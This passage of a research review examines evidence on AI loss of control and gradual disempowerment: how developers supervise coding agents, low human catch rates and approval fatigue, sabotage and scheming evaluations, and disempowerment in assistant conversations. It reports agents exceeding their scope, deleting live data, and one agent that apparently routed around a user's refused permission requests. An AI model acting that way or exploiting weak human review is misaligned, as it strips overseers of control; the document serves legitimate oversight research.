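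Changing the scenario helps in the same way as Small's theoretical replication, but scenarios from one research team may still share important features. In *SchemeArena*, for example, another language model, GPT-4o, simulated the output of every tool the agents used.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies for evidence of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the researchers independently rated each study on construct validity, content validity (whether it covers all aspects of the property), and external validity (whether its results hold outside the experiment). They settled disagreements by majority vote.

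Some studies received a "reasonable" rating for construct validity, but none did for external validity. Uuk and colleagues concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. The studies cover models released up to mid-2025, and newer experiments may be more realistic. Still, the result suggests that weak generalisation is as much a problem for influential model experiments as for interviews.

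Uuk and colleagues advise regulators not to demand equally mature evidence for every type of risk, because some dangers are harder to study safely. But Summerfield and colleagues insist that researchers should not let the seriousness of an outcome affect how they judge the evidence for it. Both can be right if people judge the strength of the evidence separately from deciding whether to act. Even weak evidence of an irreversible danger can be a good reason to take precautions.

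The same reasoning should apply to field studies. If a few staged cases of sabotage justify building better monitoring, a few interviews suggesting that developers trust passed tests should justify testing the people who do the monitoring.

Flyvbjerg's advice on choosing cases also applies to test scenarios, which researchers often design to make misbehaviour as likely as possible. Good behaviour in such a scenario is especially informative, provided that the scenario actually makes that model more likely to misbehave and the model doesn't detect that it is being tested.

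Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried to meet the second condition in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, using a setting that the models could not reliably tell apart from real use. They found no confirmed sabotage, but acknowledge that their scenarios cover only some situations and that the models' awareness that they are being tested remains a problem.

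*Scheming in the wild* (2026) criticises experiments for their low ecological validity and instead searches public sources for real incidents of scheming. A documented incident would show that scheming occurs in actual use. However, the search can find only incidents that somebody noticed and made public, so it would miss any scheming that stayed hidden.

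## Field findings that bear on loss of control

A field finding is relevant to loss of control if it changes an estimate for one of the four steps in the threat model: capability, disposition, opportunity, or detection and correction.

A hypothetical example shows how much the last two steps can matter. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, one in 10,000 of them is harmful, and someone reviews every action. If reviewers catch 90% of the 100 harmful actions, 10 get through, but if they catch only 50%, 50 get through. Fifty would also get through if the agents attempted harm five times as often and reviewers still caught 90%.

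Permissions matter as well. Say that agents take N actions, of which a share h is harmful. People review a share r of all actions and catch a share c of the harmful ones they review. The number of harmful actions that get through is then N × h × (1 − r × c). If the company lets half of all actions run without review, 55 harmful actions get through even when reviewers catch 90% of what they see: all 50 in the unreviewed half and 5 in the other. Better reviewers would barely help, since catching 99% would only bring the total down to about 50. (The formula assumes that harmful actions are equally common in both halves. A company that exempted only safe actions would do better.)

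The outcome then depends on whether anyone can stop the agent or undo its work. If people can reverse 40 of the 55 actions in time, the other 15 do lasting damage.

Field research can help estimate the catch rate and show what permissions people grant and how well they can stop a system. It reveals much less about h, which depends largely on the model's disposition. This is because an agent that behaves well in ordinary work may behave differently when it has more access, an unfamiliar task or less supervision.

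### How developers supervise agents at work

The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues bear on all three quantities that field research can inform. The 17 developers varied widely in how they handled permissions. Some spent a long time listing what an agent must never delete or which code libraries it must not use. Others kept the default settings. One used an agent that another team had set up, and believed that team had also chosen the model.

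The developers rarely watched an agent work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the developers had divided the work into small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy to check afterwards. When developers noticed trouble during a run, it was often because the run was taking unusually long or the conversation had gone on for many turns. Correcting the agent at that point often failed. One developer found that a redirected agent did not get back on track, and that it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

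Developers used four shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. They trusted passed tests, treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, skimmed its summaries and changes for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when the results agreed.

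Most of these shortcuts rely on material an agent produced, such as a plan, a summary or sometimes the tests themselves. They save time when the material is accurate, but they would not reveal anything the agent left out.

Developers did not always take shortcuts. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can follow everything a fast agent does. This defence is reasonable where mistakes are common and easy to fix, but weaker for a rare action that could do serious harm.

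Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied the moment when an agent asks for permission to run a command, change a file or use some other resource. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then used the answers to design a survey that 115 others completed. The questions about permissions went to the 107 respondents who had seen such requests or weren't sure whether they had.

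Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the worry wore off as the requests kept looking alike. Another said that with a feature due in three hours, they would read nothing, test the result and release it.

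People relax more about some requests than others. About three-quarters (76.6%) said they look harder at a request to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56.1% said they would never grant full administrator access. Most were more willing to approve actions inside an isolated environment, where a mistake could do little damage. If practitioners behave as they say they do, their catch rate should be higher for obviously dangerous requests than for routine ones.

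These are self-reports from volunteers, whom Salerno and colleagues found through professional contacts, Reddit, LinkedIn and similar channels. The researchers think the true share of people who have become less careful is probably higher than a third. The survey also shows how generous self-assessment can be, since 73% of respondents believed they fully understood what their agents did, yet 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was really taking the actions it reported.

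In one interview, a practitioner described debugging with an agent that was supposed to ask before acting. The practitioner refused several of its requests, and after a while the agent stopped asking and carried on working. The practitioner thought it had found a way around the refusals but could not tell. Salerno and colleagues note that the agent may have found an acceptable alternative, so the incident is poor evidence of a harmful disposition. It is still good evidence of a detection problem, because the practitioner could not establish whether the agent was respecting the limits they had set.

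### How often people catch a problem

Neither set of interviews can give a catch rate, because people cannot report problems they missed. Three experiments from 2026 measured catch rates, but none is a field study.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked participants to supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the agent should have done. The 34 participants who reviewed actions one at a time saw 238 of these overreaching actions in total and approved 96 (40%).

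The catch rate was far lower in a larger test that the AI company Anthropic ran on Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test, in which 1,053 paid testers did programming work in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers who saw the command early in a session caught it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

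Developers call this drop approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines as the point at which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Some of the drop may have another cause, because people who click quickly also get through more requests. But fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, since testers approved 83% of dangerous commands at the start of a session and 95% at the fiftieth request.

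The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The code was not their own and they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to support making automated checks the product's default in place of users' approval of each action.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied a harder problem, faults in finished work that looks correct. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, several of whom recalled that they didn't notice they had stopped checking until something went wrong. They then had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent in a laboratory.

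The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third, it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in the rest, it had a fault that the checks missed. According to the instructions, the checks covered only basic functions. For example, one task was to total a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers whether they are sure is therefore a poor way to find out whether they missed something.

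In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the compulsory checks. But they often only repeated the example they had been given, or asked the agent to look over its own work without telling it what to look for. To expose the refund fault, they had to try a charge followed by an equal refund and see whether the balance came to zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could reveal the fault, but in five of these they did not recognise what it meant.

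| Experiment | What participants had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Yan | Overreaching actions, 7 among 18 | 60% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent faults in finished code, 2 in 6 tasks | 39% |
| Anthropic | A dangerous command, 1 in a session of many requests | 14% |

Across the three experiments, the catch rate falls as problems become rarer. This may be a coincidence, because the experiments also differ in difficulty, participants and incentives. But if rarity does lower the catch rate, all three results overstate how often people would catch the problems relevant to loss of control, because a developer at work might answer thousands of harmless requests before seeing a seriously harmful one.

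The planted problems also differed from the ones that most worry alignment researchers. The experimenters chose them in advance, and no person or AI was trying to hide them from a particular reviewer. The catch rates are a reason not to assume that a human reviewer will notice problems, but they are less useful as estimates of how often people would catch sabotage.

Evidence from real use is more limited. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database. Such actions therefore do get past human approval outside the laboratory, but how often is unclear because flagged sessions are not typical and the total number of harmful attempts is unknown. The 6.3%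 figure also relies on a model's grading.

### Does oversight decay or change form?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so a perfectly attentive user might approve nearly all of them, and the figure alone is not evidence of carelessness. The important question is whether users who approve more pay less attention or pay attention differently.

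The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of usage records from late 2025 and early 2026. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval, which means that the agent never had to ask. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common. Users with around 10 sessions stopped the agent during about 5% of its turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

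Anthropic concludes that users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. On this view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and requiring people to approve every action would add work without necessarily making anyone safer.

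The rise in interruptions counts against the simplest account of declining oversight, in which people gradually stop paying attention. But it has other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic acknowledges. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input. The product asks for approval by default, so new users may supervise step by step only because they haven't changed the settings. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually heavy users, and they may have supervised differently from the start.

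In a sample of 500,000 interruptions sorted by Anthropic's own model, users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but none of the common reasons was that the agent was about to do something dangerous. Users who are very good at noticing that an agent has misunderstood the task can still miss a harmful command.

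Anthropic's internal records show that human input fell. In a study of its own staff, Anthropic (2025) compared 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. The average number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest run of actions without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2. In the later usage analysis, interventions also fell between August and December, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This need not mean that supervision got worse, because better agents need less help, but intervention logs don't show whether the people who didn't intervene were watching.

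Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but 3% of its requests to take a single action, which suggests that they take decisions about plans more seriously. Concentrating on plans makes sense because one decision about a plan can replace dozens of small ones, but it only works if the agent follows the plan. Developers who treat a plan as proof of what the agent did are no longer checking whether the agent followed it.

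People can also set rules in advance instead of approving actions one by one, and half of the practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they constrain agents beforehand. Yan compared the two approaches in an initial sample of 94 people and found that those who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who simply approved or refused each action. One reason may be that the rule-writers set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them during the simulated day. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw, though this figure can't be fairly compared with those of the other groups because it excludes whatever the rules had already blocked. Still, the experiment suggests that a new form of oversight can be less effective than the one it replaces.

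Supervision also seems to be lightest on the most complex work. Across businesses that build their own products on Anthropic's models, Anthropic estimates that a person was involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they did not. Only 0.8% of all the actions appeared to be irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million.

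Attention to individual requests probably declines, and experienced users probably supervise in other ways. Both readings can be true, but neither establishes whether the newer forms of supervision catch as much. To find out, researchers could plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions in the ordinary work of experienced users who had agreed to it, then compare people who approve each action with people who watch and interrupt. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose that employers plant errors to check whether reviewers are still alert. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance.

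### What research on older automation adds

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge discussed industrial plants where automatic controllers did the routine work and operators had to watch the controllers and take over when something went wrong. She argued that automation makes both jobs harder. People cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens, and operators who seldom run the process by hand lose the skill and up-to-date knowledge they need in an emergency. A more reliable system can therefore leave its operators less prepared for its rare failures.

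Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents. They connect it with automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong, and with complacency, the tendency to monitor a reliable system less. Because theirs is a position paper, each part of the argument is worth comparing with the experiments and field studies.

The part about human monitoring carries over well. The testers who had answered 50 requests caught fewer dangerous commands, and the interviewed developers seldom watched their agents. Dissanayake and colleagues also found a hint of complacency. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. A single success may have been enough to restore their trust. However, those 11 cases came from only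 six people, and across the whole experiment participants did about equally well on silent faults whether or not they had already seen a visible failure.

Developers lose touch with code they did not write. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues spent "quite a bit of time" trying to change a font size. But a developer can usually stop an agent, discard its work and start again, whereas a plant operator cannot simply abandon a chemical reaction. This advantage shrinks when agents run for longer or act directly on live systems. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but by Anthropic's count the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The loss of skill over years matters more for gradual disempowerment.

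Automation bias also appears in the new studies, for instance when developers accept code because it passed the tests or because two agents agreed. The studies do not test how the bias works when the automated system can deliberately mislead people. An autopilot with a faulty sensor gives a wrong reading, but it cannot tailor that reading to convince a particular pilot. The studies also do not test whether people could stop an agent that resisted, since the agents that developers stopped and restarted were only confused.

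One objection to applying the older research is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for people to evaluate, while an agent acts and relies on them to follow and authorise a series of steps. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them.

The laboratory evidence on adaptation is mixed. Participants who often used AI agents were no better at fixing silent faults than those who did not. General programming skill was more useful. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. But participants improved during the experiment, from fixing 28% of silent faults in the first round of tasks to 51% in the second, after Dissanayake and colleagues had shown them how their earlier solutions had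 performed. In the second round, their checks were better aimed and they understood the results more often, though they did not check more often.

This suggests that people can learn to supervise agents if they find out what they missed. Practice with the tasks may also have contributed. In ordinary work, reviewers often don't get this feedback because nobody notices the faults they missed. Employers could provide some of it by telling reviewers about faults that were discovered later.

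Mitchell and colleagues also describe how careless oversight could affect a model's disposition. Developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI systems. If developers treat approval as a sign of good work, and tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training could reward confident summaries and simplified plans over careful work. Besides letting harmful actions through, a low catch rate could then make later models more likely to produce work that looks better than it is.

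This loop is a hypothesis, but alignment researchers could test it by training one model on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from tired ones. Salerno and colleagues similarly advise that software that learns from a user's past decisions should not treat repeated clicks on "allow" as evidence that the user would want the same action approved automatically, because those clicks may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

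### How organisations get used to warning signs

Organisations, like the individual supervisors within them, can become less cautious over time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called one form of this the normalisation of deviance. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines why NASA launched the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber rings that sealed the booster rockets' joints. The design did not allow for this. Engineers and managers at NASA and its contractor analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and continued to fly. Each safe return became a reason to accept similar damage again. Vaughan concluded that the people involved had largely followed the organisation's rules. Flying with the damage looked reckless to outsiders after the accident, but it had come to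 seem normal to those involved through a series of small decisions, each building on the last.

Normalisation of deviance happens when a group notices something it did not expect, discusses it and decides to live with it. A developer who has stopped reading permission requests is a different case, because that is one person growing used to a repeated signal. The interviews by Salerno and colleagues include incidents that could start normalisation of deviance. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed others as well. Another found that an agent with full permissions sometimes created files that nobody had asked for. A team might decide that these incidents were harmless and later give the agent wider access because nothing bad had happened.

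None of the 2026 studies followed a team long enough to see whether this happens. Usage records show that users are loosening permissions, but not why. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week, according to Anthropic. Some of these users may have stopped worrying after seeing an agent overstep without apparent damage, while others may have added a sensible exception for a harmless command.

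AI agents may also differ from the shuttle in how closely people inspect them. NASA flew the shuttle rarely and inspected the boosters after each flight, so its engineers knew about the damage. A software company may run thousands of agent sessions a day and examine almost none of them, so its main problem could be that nobody sees the warning signs.

The decision to launch Challenger closely parallels the problem of judging a model's disposition. The shuttle took off in much colder weather than any before it, and the cold stiffened its rubber seals. Earlier flights had shown that damaged seals could hold in milder weather, which was weak evidence about how they would perform in freezing weather. A company makes a similar inference when it widens an agent's permissions because the agent has behaved well so far, since that good behavior occurred under narrower permissions.

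Field researchers could study how organisations respond when an agent exceeds its task by sitting in on the meetings where a team reviews incidents and decides what its agents may do. Over a year, they could record each incident, how the team explained it, and whether the agent had more or less access afterwards. Alignment researchers could then use this record to decide how much access and supervision to assume when they design a test.

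## Field findings that bear on gradual disempowerment

A company could catch every harmful action its agents attempt and still eventually stop needing its employees' judgement. Day-to-day review of agents therefore reveals little about gradual disempowerment.

### The economy, culture and the state

In *Position*, a conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people for two reasons. People control them explicitly by voting and choosing what to buy, and influence them implicitly because institutions cannot function without people. AI could weaken both the control and the influence.

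Firms pay people because they need their labour, and wages give people power as customers. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages fall, and firms have less reason to make what people want. Firms may also let AI systems decide what to buy and where to invest, which leaves fewer people who could object.

Stories, ideas and customs have so far depended on people to create them and pass them on. If AI systems produce and recommend most of them, culture could change in ways that hold people's attention without benefiting them.

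States need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Elections might continue after AI took over these roles, but citizens could no longer threaten to withdraw their labour. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that get their income from natural resources and depend less on their people. Norway shows that such a state can still be democratic, although it was a democracy before it found oil.

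*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) draws a related distinction between decisive risk, an abrupt catastrophe such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, and accumulative risk, which builds up from many less severe harms. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario as one in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually weaken society until a chain of events causes an irreversible collapse.

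Like Kasirzadeh's scenario, gradual disempowerment accumulates, but it need not end in a collapse. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, field studies would find organisations struggling more after each shock, whereas under gradual disempowerment organisations might recover quickly each time, with fewer people involved.

Each premise predicts something that an observer inside an organisation could look for:

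| Premise | What an observer would see if it were true | What an observer would see if it were false |
|---|---|---|
| Firms stop needing people | Nobody replaces staff who leave. Managers who overrule an AI system have to justify it, and gradually stop. | Staff move to other work that the firm depends on, and managers keep overruling the system. |
| Culture stops depending on people | Editors commission whatever an AI system predicts will hold attention, even when their audience says it wants something else. | Editors drop AI material that audiences dislike, and people pay more for human work. |
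| The state stops needing citizens | Complaints and appeals no longer change how an agency works, and officials cannot explain or alter its decisions. | Successful appeals lead to new rules, and officials can suspend the system. |
| The changes reinforce one another | A company that supplies an agency's AI also advises on its policy, and the agency has lost the staff who could judge the advice. | The agency acts against the supplier's interests or switches to another. |
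| People cannot reverse the process | An organisation tries to return work to people and fails, because nobody can do it or because competitors would take its customers. | The organisation switches the system off for a month and copes. |

A study of one organisation could not confirm or refute the whole argument. A firm that stops needing its accountants may need more engineers, and people might keep control of the state after losing most of their economic power.

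### Would people notice and reverse it?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh model only feedback that makes matters worse. In their models, societies slide towards catastrophe without serious conflict or opposition. He points out that people act on their interpretation of events, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Likewise, people who expect AI to make them powerless may organise against it early. He calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life that comes from expecting advanced AI and could happen before the technology arrives.

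This is a real gap in the argument, but Jedlička does not estimate how strong the opposition would be. Kulveit and colleagues can also reply that its main methods, such as strikes, would lose force as employers came to need workers less. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether people would organise while they still had leverage. Jedlička uses modern weapons to show that technology creates options and people decide whether to take them, but competing governments repeatedly took them, so the example is not very reassuring.

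People would probably notice some of the changes, such as lost jobs and unanswered complaints, and assistants that served their users well could also warn them. According to Kulveit and colleagues, noticing the changes may not be enough to stop them. A firm or country that holds back alone may lose to others that don't, and AI could give states enough influence over culture and behaviour to make collective resistance harder.

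Another objection is that people could stay rich after their labour had lost its value, by living on shares in AI companies or on taxes collected from those companies. However, many people own no shares, and both arrangements rely on the state to keep enforcing them. Pensioners do little paid work but are still treated well in many democracies, which suggests that votes can protect people without economic leverage. But those democracies still depend on other people's work.

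In an Effective Altruism Forum comment on Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett asks whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad. He is questioning their value judgement rather than their forecast. The aristocracy lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, and few people now regard that as a disaster. The comparison is imperfect because power passed from aristocrats to other people. If it passed to AI systems, no one outside the disempowered group would have reason to protect human interests, except perhaps the systems themselves.

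### Disempowerment in conversations with an assistant

The largest study of real use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It came from Anthropic and two academic partners. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Sharma and colleagues define people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the study mainly measures the potential for each kind of harm. One AI model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

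| Potential harm | A severe case | Severe | Moderate or severe | Signs that the harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot. | 0.076% | at least 0.48% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant. | 0.01% to 0.076% | at least 0.53% | none found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. | 0.01% to 0.076% | at least 0.88% | 0.018% |

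(The figures for "moderate or severe" come from dividing the number of conversations that Sharma and colleagues grouped for closer analysis by 1.5 million.)

Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in which the assistant seriously risked distorting someone's beliefs. Personal subjects carried the most risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

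The assistant emphatically agreed with what users already suspected more often than it invented falsehoods, which it rarely did. Users then built on its agreement. Some users sent messages it had written for them and immediately regretted it, and one summary quotes the phrase "it wasn't me".

The ratings are approximate. The model came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would pass it on any set with few severe cases. Looking for signs of actual harm in the conversations probably misses many cases, because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

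Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, especially from around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot fully explain the increase. Other possible causes include new models, users becoming more open about their problems, and a change in who leaves ratings.

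Users rated interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms more favourably than average. They also gave above-average ratings where they appeared to have adopted false beliefs, probably because they did not realise anything was wrong. Ratings were much lower where users had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own, since they often expressed regret.

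Sharma and colleagues then tested whether training might encourage such behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers and used a preference model, which predicts the answers people would favour, to choose among Claude's responses. This did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers. The alignment experiment drew unusually directly on records of use because people at one company had access to both the conversations and the preference model.

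### From one user's judgement to collective influence

Misleading many users would not necessarily reduce people's collective influence. If an assistant persuades 1% of voters to switch between two parties, the gap between the parties changes by two percentage points when they all switch the same way, but not at all when half switch in each direction. The effect depends on whether the errors push people in the same direction and on who benefits, neither of which can be seen in a single conversation.

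People can also lose collective influence while their judgement stays sound. A citizen may understand a policy, know that it conflicts with their values and vote against it, but have no effect because the state no longer depends on citizens. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the individual harms they measured.

One possible connection between field findings and gradual disempowerment is that teams of people and AI systems may outcompete people working alone before AI replaces people. If those teams produce work that does not reflect their human members' values, important institutions could drift away from what people want. Researchers could test this by asking workers, some months later, whether they still endorse decisions they made with AI and decisions they made without it, then comparing the answers.

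*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* offers a mathematical account of how one person's reliance might grow. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, assumes that a share r of a person's behaviour follows an AI adviser's instructions. In each round, a fraction d of this reliance fades, while the adviser's messages convert a fraction g of the remaining independent behaviour:

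new r = (1 − d) × r + g × (1 − r)

If g and d stay constant, reliance settles at g / (g + d). With g at 10% and d at 5%, two-thirds of the person's behaviour eventually follows the advice. If the adviser then stops encouraging reliance, it fades by 5% per round and halves in about 14 rounds.

Oberman proves that an adviser rewarded for users' approval can have an incentive to build reliance if the relationship lasts long enough. In his example, the best strategy includes building reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not 15. Resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive. The result fits the favourable ratings that Sharma and colleagues found, but it uses no human data, so the 16-round threshold is not a prediction about real users.

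An assistant can also disempower other people by helping its user. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which leaves the team with fewer choices. They simulated an assistant, its user and a bystander moving around a grid with walls and boxes. They then measured how much the bystander's actions affected what happened next, and compared this with the result for a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

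The assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the simulated environments. The share depended heavily on the assistant's objective and abilities, and the simulated bystanders could not adapt or complain as real colleagues would. Even so, surveys of satisfied users could miss this kind of loss, because the people who lose influence may not be users.

### Loss of skill

Human skill matters most at the last step of gradual disempowerment, because an institution can return work to people only if some of them can still do it.

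The best-known recent evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

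The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suggest that regular use of AI had made them less attentive or less skilled when they worked without it.

This was an observational study, and other things changed too. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, up from 795. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the extra workload could have lowered detection. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, although such tools usually increase detection. The doctors may have lost skill that the AI only partly made up for, or the patients or working conditions may have changed. The study did not test whether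 the doctors' detection rates recovered after a period without AI.

Evidence from aviation suggests that some skills last longer than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, planning the next step and recognising failed instruments. If this pattern applies elsewhere, an official who relies on AI might still know how to complete a form after losing the ability to tell when a case is unusual.

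People may also fail to learn a skill at all. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did better during practice, but 17% worse than the control group in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the harm. If new staff similarly fail to learn, an organisation could lose its expertise as experienced staff retire, even if none of them became less skilled.

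People can lose a skill without losing influence. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. The loss becomes a problem when people need the skill to judge an institution's decisions or to manage without a supplier they want to leave.

### Automated benefits in Australia and the Netherlands

Two scandals over public benefits show how an administration can stop responding to the people it governs. Neither involved advanced AI, and in both, people made the most harmful choices. The cases are useful because official inquiries documented how the problems started, why complaints failed and what eventually worked.

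Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, compared the income that benefit recipients had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. The system spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 between July and December, then lost her job and received benefits from January to June. She correctly reported no income for those months. The system would assume she had earned A$500 every two weeks throughout the year and calculate a debt. She would then have to prove she did not owe it, sometimes with payslips several years old.

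Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this kind of averaging was inconsistent with the law, but ministers and officials went ahead. From 2017, some tribunal members ruled that particular debts had no legal basis. The department did not appeal, and decisions at that level were not published, so even when individual complaints succeeded, it could keep using the method on everyone else.

Journalists and campaigners collected recipients' stories, and legal aid lawyers took test cases to the Federal Court. In November 2019, the government conceded in one case that the debt was invalid. A judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government agreed to refund or cancel the debts, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

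The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay entire childcare allowances, often over small errors. It also used an algorithm to select applications for checking. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the algorithm treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. Officials reviewed the high-risk applications, but according to the report they were not told why the system had selected them, so they had little basis for disagreeing with it.

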